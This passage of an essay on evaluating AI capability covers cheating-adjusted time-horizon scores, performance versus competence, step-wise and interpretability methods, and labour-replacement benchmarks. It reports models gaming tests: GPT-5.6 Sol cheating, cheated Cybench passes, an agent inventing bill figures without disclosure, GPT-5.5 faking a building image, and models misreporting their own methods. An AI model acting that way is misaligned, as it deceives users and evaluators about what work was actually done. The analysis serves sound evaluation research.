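METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR says that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The third figure is far outside the range METR trusts its tasks to measure.

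Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes about 4.6 doublings. The horizon of leading models had recently been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so a forecaster who used it would see nothing unusual, while one who used the highest would conclude that AI had leapt ahead.

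METR still reached a conclusion, but it had to rely on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend instead. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that the review didn't change its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

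Even the 11.3-hour figure doesn't measure ability alone. METR believes that the wording of the task instructions and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might have turned some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating into honest successes and raised the standard figure if the model resembles Opus 4.8, but they would have changed little if it cheated mainly where it was stuck. Only another run with clearer rules could show which is true, and METR's post doesn't report one. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks. These should make long horizons easier to measure, but they don't settle how to score an exploit.

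In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that the calculation also leaves out human failures, because METR takes the length of a task from the average time of the people who succeeded. Taking the failures into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the omission matters much more for claims about a single model than for claims about the trend. Cheating could affect the trend as well if newer models cheat more than older ones.

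### What to report

Readers can recalculate any of the three scores if the evaluator publishes four counts: honest passes, passes by cheating, failures that involved cheating, and honest failures. The evaluator should give these counts separately for easy and hard tasks, because an overall cheating rate of 10% could mean occasional cheating at every difficulty or cheating on nearly every hard task. The evaluator should also report how many tasks still have data after attempts that involved cheating are discarded.

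The evaluator should choose the headline score to suit the purpose of the test and report the other two beside it, each with its interval. In a test of possible harm, the headline score should count every success that would also work outside the test. Someone choosing a model for honest work should look first at the score that counts cheating as failure. The score that discards runs with cheating is useful mainly as a check, and an evaluator who has only that score should say how much data it leaves out.

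The evaluation report should also state the exact rules given to the model, the tools it had, how the evaluator looked for cheating, and how many flagged transcripts a person read. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, though their scores had looked comparable. It realised this only when it read transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

Developers often leave this information out. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed published reports from the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly 100% on Cybench and called the benchmark saturated. In the researchers' own run without rules, the same model passed 20 of the 23 medium-difficulty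 challenges, and 5 of those passes involved cheating. Their setup differed from Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's score was inflated, but readers can't tell from Anthropic's report whether it was.

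## Testing which method the model used

A transcript can show that a model opened an answer file, but it often doesn't show how the model worked out an answer itself. Evaluators need to know the method if they are asking whether a model can do a task as humans do. The method also matters to evaluators who are asking whether the model can find any solution and want to predict whether its success will carry over to new tasks.

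Psychologists have the same problem with people, and they distinguish *performance* from *competence*. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may do well in an exam only by cheating, or may know the material but do badly because of panic. A score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has the ability.

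To test which method the model used, an evaluator can ask it for the rule behind its answer, vary details of the task that shouldn't matter, score each step of the human method separately, or inspect the model's internal computation.

### Asking for the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three AI models to state their rules while solving puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 problems. Its designers meant the problems to be easy for people.

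In one puzzle, each grid contains several objects, and the rule is to remove the top one and the bottom one. A human participant and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote rules to that effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. It could use colour numbers because the models received the grids as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. The digits are arbitrary labels, but the rule happened to fit all the examples. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which didn't fit all the examples.

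The researchers classed Claude's rule as correct and intended, Gemini's as correct but unintended, and o3's as incorrect. Gemini's rule led to a wrong grid, but unintended rules often produce correct grids. In another puzzle, the solver must output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the colours that appeared least often, sorted their numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to be the right colour.

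The table shows how often each solver produced the correct grid and how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. The models could run Python code. The rule figures for the text condition and the rule figure for people are derived from the shares that Beger and colleagues published.

| Solver | Form of the puzzle | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Images | 73% | at least 54% |
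| o3 | Text | 76% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60% | 46% |
| o3 | Images | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 6% | 24% |

With text, o3 scored slightly higher than people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, people's share would have been about the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, since 91% of the human rules clear enough to classify were intended.

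o3 was much more accurate than Claude on these puzzles, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Much of o3's lead came from grids that it got right with some other rule.

When the models see images, accuracy instead understates how often they find the intended rule. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, and they often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Gemini got 6% of the grids right but worked out the intended rule for almost a quarter of them.

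An evaluation can miss an ability just because of how the model formats its answers. Without Python, Claude's accuracy on text puzzles rose from 60% to 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids in other formats, such as those with extra brackets around the rows.

People saw pictures, while the models got their high scores from digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they were given digits. Millière and Rathkopf use a dispute about grammar to show that unequal conditions can reverse a result. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

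Classifying the rules also takes judgment. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them on average. A model's rule for the same puzzle can also change between runs. Over three runs on a smaller set of puzzles, the rule fell into the same class every time for only a little over half the puzzles. The percentages therefore describe how a model tends to approach these puzzles, and a single unintended rule is weak evidence about how it would solve the same puzzle on another run.

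The larger worry is that a model may not have used the rule it stated. Models don't reliably disclose cheating, so evaluators have reason to be cautious about models' other reports about themselves. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule would produce the model's grid in more than 90% of cases. Such a match is most informative when the stated and intended rules give different grids. If a model's stated rule is to sort the shapes by colour number, and its grid contains the mistake that such sorting would cause, the model probably did sort them that way. When both rules give the same grid, a match can't show which one the model followed.

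### Changing what shouldn't matter

An evaluator who doubts a model's explanation can change the task and see whether the model still succeeds. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver must find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, presumably because other shapes covered part of the bottom one. This worked on the examples and would have worked on all three test grids. It would fail if the shape on top were a thin cross, which fills little of the rectangle around it.

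Three test grids are too few to expose a shortcut like this. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, with ten test grids each. They tested eight *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

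A model that solves only some of a puzzle's grids may have found a shortcut that works only on some of them, or it may be using the right rule but making mistakes in applying it. With a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid, it would solve all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The main results don't show which explanation is correct, because Mondorf and colleagues scored the grids but did not classify the models' stated rules.

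Part of the problem may be that three examples leave too many rules that fit. A much smaller network, trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. When trained on 24 examples of each, it solved all ten in 58%, more than any of the eight larger models.

So the results from newer models don't clearly change the first study's conclusion. The recent open-weight models are still inconsistent, but neither study classified the rules produced by 2026's leading proprietary models, which may use the intended concepts more often. The models averaged 54% accuracy on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so models may have seen them in training, but some of the new puzzles may also be harder.

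A more systematic approach is to decide in advance which features of a task should matter. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues recommend labelling every test item with its relevant features, which should affect its difficulty, and its irrelevant features, which should not. For a self-driving car, fog is relevant but the colour of an obstacle is not. If the car can really drive, its success rate should fall gradually as the fog thickens and stay the same when an obstacle changes colour.

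In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden contrasts capability-oriented evaluation with performance-oriented evaluation. A performance-oriented result might be that a program solved 80% of a set of mazes, while a capability-oriented result might be the size of the largest maze it reliably solves. Unlike the percentage, that size doesn't depend on which mazes the evaluator happened to include.

Burnell and colleagues give an example in which a program reaches a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If the evaluator adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the program, and it succeeds in all of them, its score rises to about 95% (1,050 of 1,100) although it is no better at finding its way around. Success rates reported separately by difficulty would still be 50% for the original trials, and 100% for the easy ones.

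The researchers then looked again at a 2019 competition in which programs had to find rewards in a simulated arena. They compared 68 programs on 99 simple tasks. They treated the reward's size, distance and whether it was in front of the program as relevant, and its colour and left or right position as irrelevant.

Two of the programs, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar overall scores. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and worse otherwise. Sparklemotion's success showed little relation to the reward's size or distance, but it did better when the reward was on its left than on its right. A general method for reaching rewards would work about equally well on both sides, so the difference is evidence about how Sparklemotion works as well as how often it succeeds.

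The same approach can test whether language models rely on the digits in grid puzzles. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an ampersand for 2, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1, the older puzzle collection that ConceptARC resembles, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Averaged over two runs, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. The drop is large for a change that shouldn't matter, but the model kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, so most of its success there can't have depended on the digits.

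A drop like this may also occur because the change made the task harder in some unrelated way. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which the solver has to change one string of letters the way another string was changed. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people or better. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did much worse with a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool such as Python. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet.

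An evaluator could check this by asking the model to do only the counting. If the model can count through the scrambled alphabet but still gets the analogies wrong, counting isn't the problem. An evaluator could also ask GPT-5.2 to copy grids made of symbols, to find out if it has trouble reading them.

The ADeLe Team extends capability-oriented evaluation to language models and a wide range of tasks. Their system rates each test question by how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. It then plots a model's success rate against the level of each demand. For example, a model might answer nearly all questions that demand little quantitative reasoning and almost none that demand a lot.

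The ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its designers claim. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities the designers said they were measuring with the abilities the questions required. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%. These figures depend on the team's own list of abilities and rubrics, so another group might score the same benchmarks differently.

The ratings also help predict results on tasks the system has not seen. Given one question that a model got right and another that it got wrong, the system gave the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time across the 15 models tested. Guessing would give 50%. The team built this version in early 2025 and acknowledges that models have improved greatly since.

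ADeLe's ratings describe what a question demands, not how the model answered it, so a model that answers hard reasoning questions from memory will have a profile that shows strong reasoning. The mistake will show only when the model does worse than its profile predicts on questions it can't have memorised.

Varying the task in general has a similar limit. It can show that a method fails when some feature changes, but an evaluator can't vary a feature they haven't thought of. And if the model keeps succeeding, it could be using any method that still works after the changes, whether or not a person would use it.

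### Scoring the steps of the human method

An evaluator can also test whether a model can carry out each step that a person would take. This is particularly useful when a model almost never completes the whole task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their *milestone method* divides a task into steps that have to come in a fixed order, and measures how often the model completes each step when somebody has already completed the earlier ones. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

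P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a task has two steps, and the model completes each of them one time in 20. It should complete the whole task one time in 400. An evaluator who ran 100 complete attempts would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With roughly the same amount of work, the evaluator could run each step 100 times, see about five successes at each, and estimate the overall rate much more precisely.

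The formula assumes that the model must go through every step. Suppose a person would read a confidential file by finding a website's login page, recovering a password and opening the file. If a model succeeds at these steps 90%, 10% and 80% of the time, the milestone estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 7%.

But suppose the model guesses the file's direct address whenever it fails to recover the password, and is right half the time. Of the attempts that find the login page, 8% then reach the file with the password (0.1 × 0.8) and another 45% reach it by the address (0.9 × 0.5). The model's true success rate is 0.9 × 0.53, or about 48%, nearly seven times the estimate.

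Other researchers found this problem when they compared milestone estimates with measured success rates on ten tasks that involved running code and solving maths and logic questions. They mostly used GPT-4o, and ran each step and each complete task 100 times. At first they counted a run as a success only if the model gave the right answer at every step, in order. The measured rate then fell within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When they instead counted every run that ended with the right answer, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were mostly too low.

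Models found several ways around the expected steps. In one problem, a model calculated a speed in marathons per hour when the researchers expected kilometres per hour. Another task included a choice among 12 options, so a model that had failed the earlier steps still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly.

Such an underestimate is dangerous if the evaluator wants to limit harm, but it isn't necessarily an error if the evaluator is asking whether the model can do the task as humans do. In the example of the confidential file, 7% correctly estimates how often the model succeeds by the route a person would take, while 48% is how often it succeeds by any route. A model that succeeds much more often than its step scores predict may have found an unexpected route, so someone should read the transcripts to find out.

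The milestone estimate can also be too high, because a person's work may give the model a better starting point than its own work would. On one of the ten tasks, the model rarely completed the first step, and its solutions were poor when it did. The researchers then had it start the second step from a person's solution, which gave an estimated success rate of 4.3% for the whole task, compared with a measured rate of 1%.

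Scoring each step works best when the steps are unavoidable. One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks was to set up a Bitcoin wallet by downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address, and these steps seem hard to reorder or skip. However, the order hardly matters when fixing a program with several bugs. Step scores also don't show how the model completes each step. A model could pass a step that requires a password by finding the password in a leftover file, so an evaluator who cares about subskills may have to vary the steps too.

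### Looking inside the model

Researchers can study a model's method more directly through *mechanistic interpretability*, which examines the numbers a network computes between the question and the answer. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it had read a puzzle's examples. They then tested whether puzzles with something in common produced more similar states than puzzles without it.

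Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the same layer, puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts were closer together about 65% of the time. The model seems to organise puzzles more by the operation they require than by the concepts the designers intended.

Mondorf and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. A network can contain information that it never uses. To show that a model relies on an internal feature, researchers have to alter the feature and check whether the answer changes as expected.

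Addition is a good test case because people and networks can do it in very different ways. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2022) examined a small network trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 5 is 3. The network learned to represent each number as a rotation around a circle and to combine the rotations. Children aren't taught to add this way, but the method gave correct answers for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

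During training, the network had also memorised the answers to particular sums, which interfered with its general method. Millière and Rathkopf point out that even after the network had formed the general method, its scores on new sums stayed low until it lost the memorised answers. An evaluator who tested it at that stage would have concluded that it could only memorise. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same task, so the question of which method a model uses may not have a single answer.

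Large language models may add differently from these small networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. For example, if the estimate only placed the sum between 88 and 97, the last digit would be enough to identify it, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

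When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The network had used a different method. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add.

This weakens the case for trusting stated rules, but it doesn't show that the rules in the ConceptARC study were wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer after giving it. The ConceptARC models could reason at length before answering, and the answer format put the rule before the grid. They could therefore use the rule while writing the grid, though they may still have followed a different one.

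Interpretability is also much harder to use than the other tests. Outside evaluators usually can't see the internal states of proprietary models, and tracing how a model does hours of software work is much harder than tracing how it adds two two-digit numbers. In most evaluations, evaluators can use interpretability to check a specific suspicion about a model's method, but they still need to test its behaviour.

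### When the method only has to be general

People don't learn to add by the circular method or by Claude's combination of an estimate and a last digit. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this alone is no reason to deny that a model can add. They call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to assume that a model's method lacks generality because it differs from the human one. In their view, the method should be judged by whether it is robust and works on new cases. By that standard, a network that learns a general procedure for addition is competent, however strange the procedure, but one that looks up memorised sums is not, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in its table.

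By this standard, the clock-addition network passes. Gemini's rule about colour numbers fails because it would give wrong answers if someone renumbered the colours, not because no person would think of it. Harding and Sharadin's complete table of two-digit sums passes only if the model will never have to add longer numbers.

Claude's method is harder to judge. For the method to work on its own, the estimate has to narrow the answer down to a range of ten. That takes only rough accuracy for two-digit numbers, but for nine-digit numbers the estimate must be accurate to about one part in 100 million. Carrying digits repeats the same few small steps however long the numbers are. If the model had only the method that Lindsey and colleagues traced, it would probably do badly on long sums, though it might do better by writing out the working. Giving it long sums would test this. A strange method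 is a good reason to test for generality, but it doesn't show that the model will fail.

The argument for requiring a human method is stronger when an evaluator wants to draw a broad conclusion from a narrow test. Beger and colleagues note that a person who solves the puzzle about the top and bottom objects could probably do the same with objects of any size, shape or colour. We know this from long experience of people, but we have no such experience of a system that sorts shapes by their colour numbers, so the same score supports a much narrower conclusion about the system. Beger and colleagues object to people who take high scores on such puzzles as proof that models reason with the concepts humans use, though they don't call the unintended rules mistakes.

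In such cases, likeness to humans is mainly a substitute for evidence that the model's ability is general. An evaluator who can test the model on a sample of the tasks it will face doesn't need the substitute. A shop that wants its bills added up can test the model on thousands of varied bills, including very long ones, and ignore how it adds. The same is true of proving theorems or predicting protein shapes, where success has a clear standard and copying people's mistakes would only make the results worse.

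Sometimes the evaluator wants the model to resemble people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also share their errors, doubts and disagreements. A researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents needs a human-like system. Someone who works closely with a model may also need one, because people can more easily predict a partner that thinks as they do.

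Tests with a single right answer can be bad at measuring whether a model responds as people do. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to rate items from nine benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and social situations. On average, people's responses agreed with the official answers only about 70% of the time. On one benchmark, which asked whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scored 100% on that benchmark would answer very differently from the people it was supposed to resemble.

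Evaluation is hardest when nobody knows yet what the tasks will be, so the evaluator can't sample them in advance. A humanlike method is then useful evidence of what else the model can do, because the evaluator knows roughly what else people with the same subskills can do. But the resemblance has to hold in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones, and the Go program KataGo failed in unusual cases to play like the strong player it resembled.

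## Judging whether a model can replace human labour

Hubinger asked the method question because an evaluator may want to know whether a model can replicate complex human labour. He gave this reason in one sentence of a comment thread, but it is sensible. An employer who hires an accountant gets someone who can also do next year's accounts, whereas a hack that produces this year's figures may be useless for next year's.

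Employers usually pay for results, so a model may replace human labour without doing the task as humans do. Washing machines have replaced a lot of it, though they don't rub clothes against a board.

### Machines that replaced workers without copying them

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) discusses a problem named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. A good driver can't state everything she knows about driving, so a programmer can't turn it all into rules. Autor describes two ways around this. One is machine learning, in which a program infers the rules from examples. The other is *environmental control*, in which engineers change the workplace so that the machine no longer needs the skill.

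Autor's clearest case is the warehouse. Large online retailers employed "pickers", who ran and climbed among the shelves to find goods, then boxed and labelled them. When he wrote, no robot could do this job at a reasonable cost. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, instead made robots that drive under free-standing racks of shelves, lift them slightly off the floor and carry them to people. Software routes the racks, and people still do all the handling of goods, using a laser pointer that marks which item to pack.

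Kiva warehouse robots could replace much of pickers' labour even though they couldn't do the picker's job. They carried shelves to the pickers but couldn't recognise or grasp items, so they would have failed an evaluation that asked whether they could pick as humans do. In an ordinary warehouse with fixed shelves, they would also have failed one that asked whether they could pick by any method. If walking and searching take up six hours of a ten-hour shift, and robots take over all of that, four people can pick what ten picked before.

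A test that keeps the workplace as it is may underestimate a model, whether the test accepts any solution or requires the model to work as humans do. For example, a model that can't read scanned invoices will fail a test of a bookkeeper's work, but a company could ask its suppliers to send the same figures as a data file. This is a more serious objection to Hubinger's claim than the washing machine.

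Autor thinks commentators overstate how much machines substitute for workers and overlook how much machines make workers more productive. He doesn't conclude that machines can replace nearly everyone. Automation also sometimes uses much the same method as people. He notes, for example, that payroll software follows nearly the same procedure that clerks once followed by hand.

### The parts of a job that nobody lists

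Another of Autor's examples supports Hubinger's view. Car factories use robots to install windshields, but companies that replace broken windshields use technicians. A technician has to remove the broken glass, prepare the frame and fit the new windshield, which took far more adaptability than any robot had at the time. A robot would have done well on a test that covered only installing windshields on an assembly line, but the result would have been a very poor guide to whether it could replace the technician.

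Most jobs include tasks and exceptions that are missing from the job description. For example, a bookkeeper notices that an invoice is ten times the usual amount and phones the supplier. Evaluators can't test for all of these because nobody can list them. But if a model does the listed work using the same subskills as a person, that is some evidence that it will manage the unlisted work, much of which requires those subskills.

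Exceptions matter less if the model can recognise them. Suppose all of a job's tasks take equally long, and a model does 95% of them perfectly but fails at the rest. If it reliably passes the rest to a person, one person can cover the exceptions from 20 such jobs. If it can't tell which tasks it will fail at, somebody has to check everything. The self-driving car that Google was testing in 2014 depended on this ability to recognise exceptions. It followed a detailed map that people had prepared by hand, and when the road differed from the map, such as when there was an unexpected detour, it signalled for its human operator to take over.

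Autor reported that computer scientists disagreed about whether machine learning would match people as computing power and data grew. Some expected it to, while others suspected that it would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

### How agents and people do the same work

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly. They chose 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each, 48 people in all. Four AI agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands, run once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4.

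The researchers recorded every action and images of the screen. Their software split each recording where the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged pieces that belonged together and labelled each step with its goal, such as "create the slide deck". Finally, a language model matched each agent's steps with each person's, and the researchers corrected the matches.

At this level, agents and people worked in much the same way. They shared 83.0% of their steps, and the shared steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. People who worked without AI shared about as many steps with one another (84.0%).

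Within the steps, agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used visual software such as PowerPoint. When Wang and colleagues compared the finer steps, agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. So whether the agents worked "as humans do" depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work.

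The agents followed the human steps, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. In one task, which people found trivial, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. The agent couldn't read the scans, so it made up plausible figures and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this.

The invented bills also cast some doubt on the 83.0% figure. Wang and colleagues admit that the step labels often just restate the user's instruction, so an agent that makes up five bills may get the label "extract data from the bills". An evaluator who compares only the labels will count the agent's step as matching that of the person who read the actual bills.

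Showing the agent the human method sometimes helped. When the researchers gave it a person's workflow of viewing the bills one at a time, extracting the data from each and combining the results, it completed the task correctly. The same approach failed on a data analysis task where an agent couldn't navigate the file directory. That agent probably already knew the steps but couldn't carry one of them out.

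The study also included a task to design a company's web page. Two of the three freelancers made pages that worked on phones and tablets as well as laptops, though the instructions didn't ask for this. Every agent made a page for laptops only, a difference that a client would probably have noticed within a day.

On tasks that both agents and humans completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. Humans charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The study is weak evidence about what current agents get wrong, because it covered only 16 tasks and used agents from 2025. It gives better support for the finding that a model can follow the same broad steps as a person without having the skills each step requires.

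### Judging the finished work

Other researchers ignore how a model does a task and ask people in the trade whether the result is good enough. For *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, based on their own work. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be as good as the expert's or better, the highest score among the models tested. Newer models would probably score higher.

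GDPval's instructions are unusually complete. Each task supplies all the context, and none requires talking to anyone. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what it needed. Finding out what the boss wants is a large part of many jobs, and the main GDPval score barely measures how well a model can do this.

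*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 whole freelance projects, such as animating a video or drawing a floor plan. Freelancers had already been paid to complete most of them. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring rubrics, but found that work could satisfy the items on a rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

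When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. These were cheaper than average, making up about 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). GPT-5 completed 1.7%, although experts had preferred its work to a professional's in 39% of GDPval comparisons. The two tests used different tasks and different software around the model, so either figure alone would be a misleading measure of how much work GPT-5 could do.

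Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The evaluators could assess Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to it. If it had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%.

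The evaluators also tried using AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of work AI agents do badly.

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% against the standards that Epoch expects of people. Earning 65% of the points on a rubric is very different from completing 65% of the tasks, because a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be useless until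 somebody supplies the rest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including newer versions of those two, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

None of these tests measures how a model did the work, but results on a broad enough test can be evidence about its subskills. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the electronic calculator replaced the people who did arithmetic for a living, but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without overfitting to it, would probably have many of the general skills people have, and could therefore learn new jobs as they arose. This seems right for a model that scores near 100% on very varied work, but is much less clear for one that scores 16%, because the projects it completes may have a lot in common.

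The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that involve working in a team or dealing with the client, such as project management and tutoring, so even a perfect score would leave that work untested.

### Code that passes its tests

Software has automated tests, so evaluators can compare what a test accepts with what people accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) makes this comparison. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, and merging one adds it to the official version. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests.

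Maintainers also reject some human code and don't always agree with one another, so METR included human-written changes in the review as a baseline. Suppose the maintainers accept 80% of human changes that a project had already merged, and 40% of the AI's. The AI's raw rejection rate of 60% would make it look worse than it is, because its changes are accepted half as often as changes known to be good enough. METR's figure of roughly half already includes such an adjustment.

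The reasons for rejection also matter because an employer might accept untidy code but not code that doesn't work. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, daily.dev's summary of the study, gives reasons that include poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to do the main thing the change was for. So some of the rejected code had passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.

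The agents in METR's study, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only small repairs, and METR doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. The study is good evidence that a test score overstates how much finished work a model delivers unaided, but weaker evidence about how much it could deliver with a reviewer's help.

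Code that a maintainer accepts still has to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. This gap could exist even if all the extra code were good. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job would take 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the time it used to, which would allow 30% more releases. The extra code could also be less useful than the old code, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

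### What sixty passes in a hundred are worth

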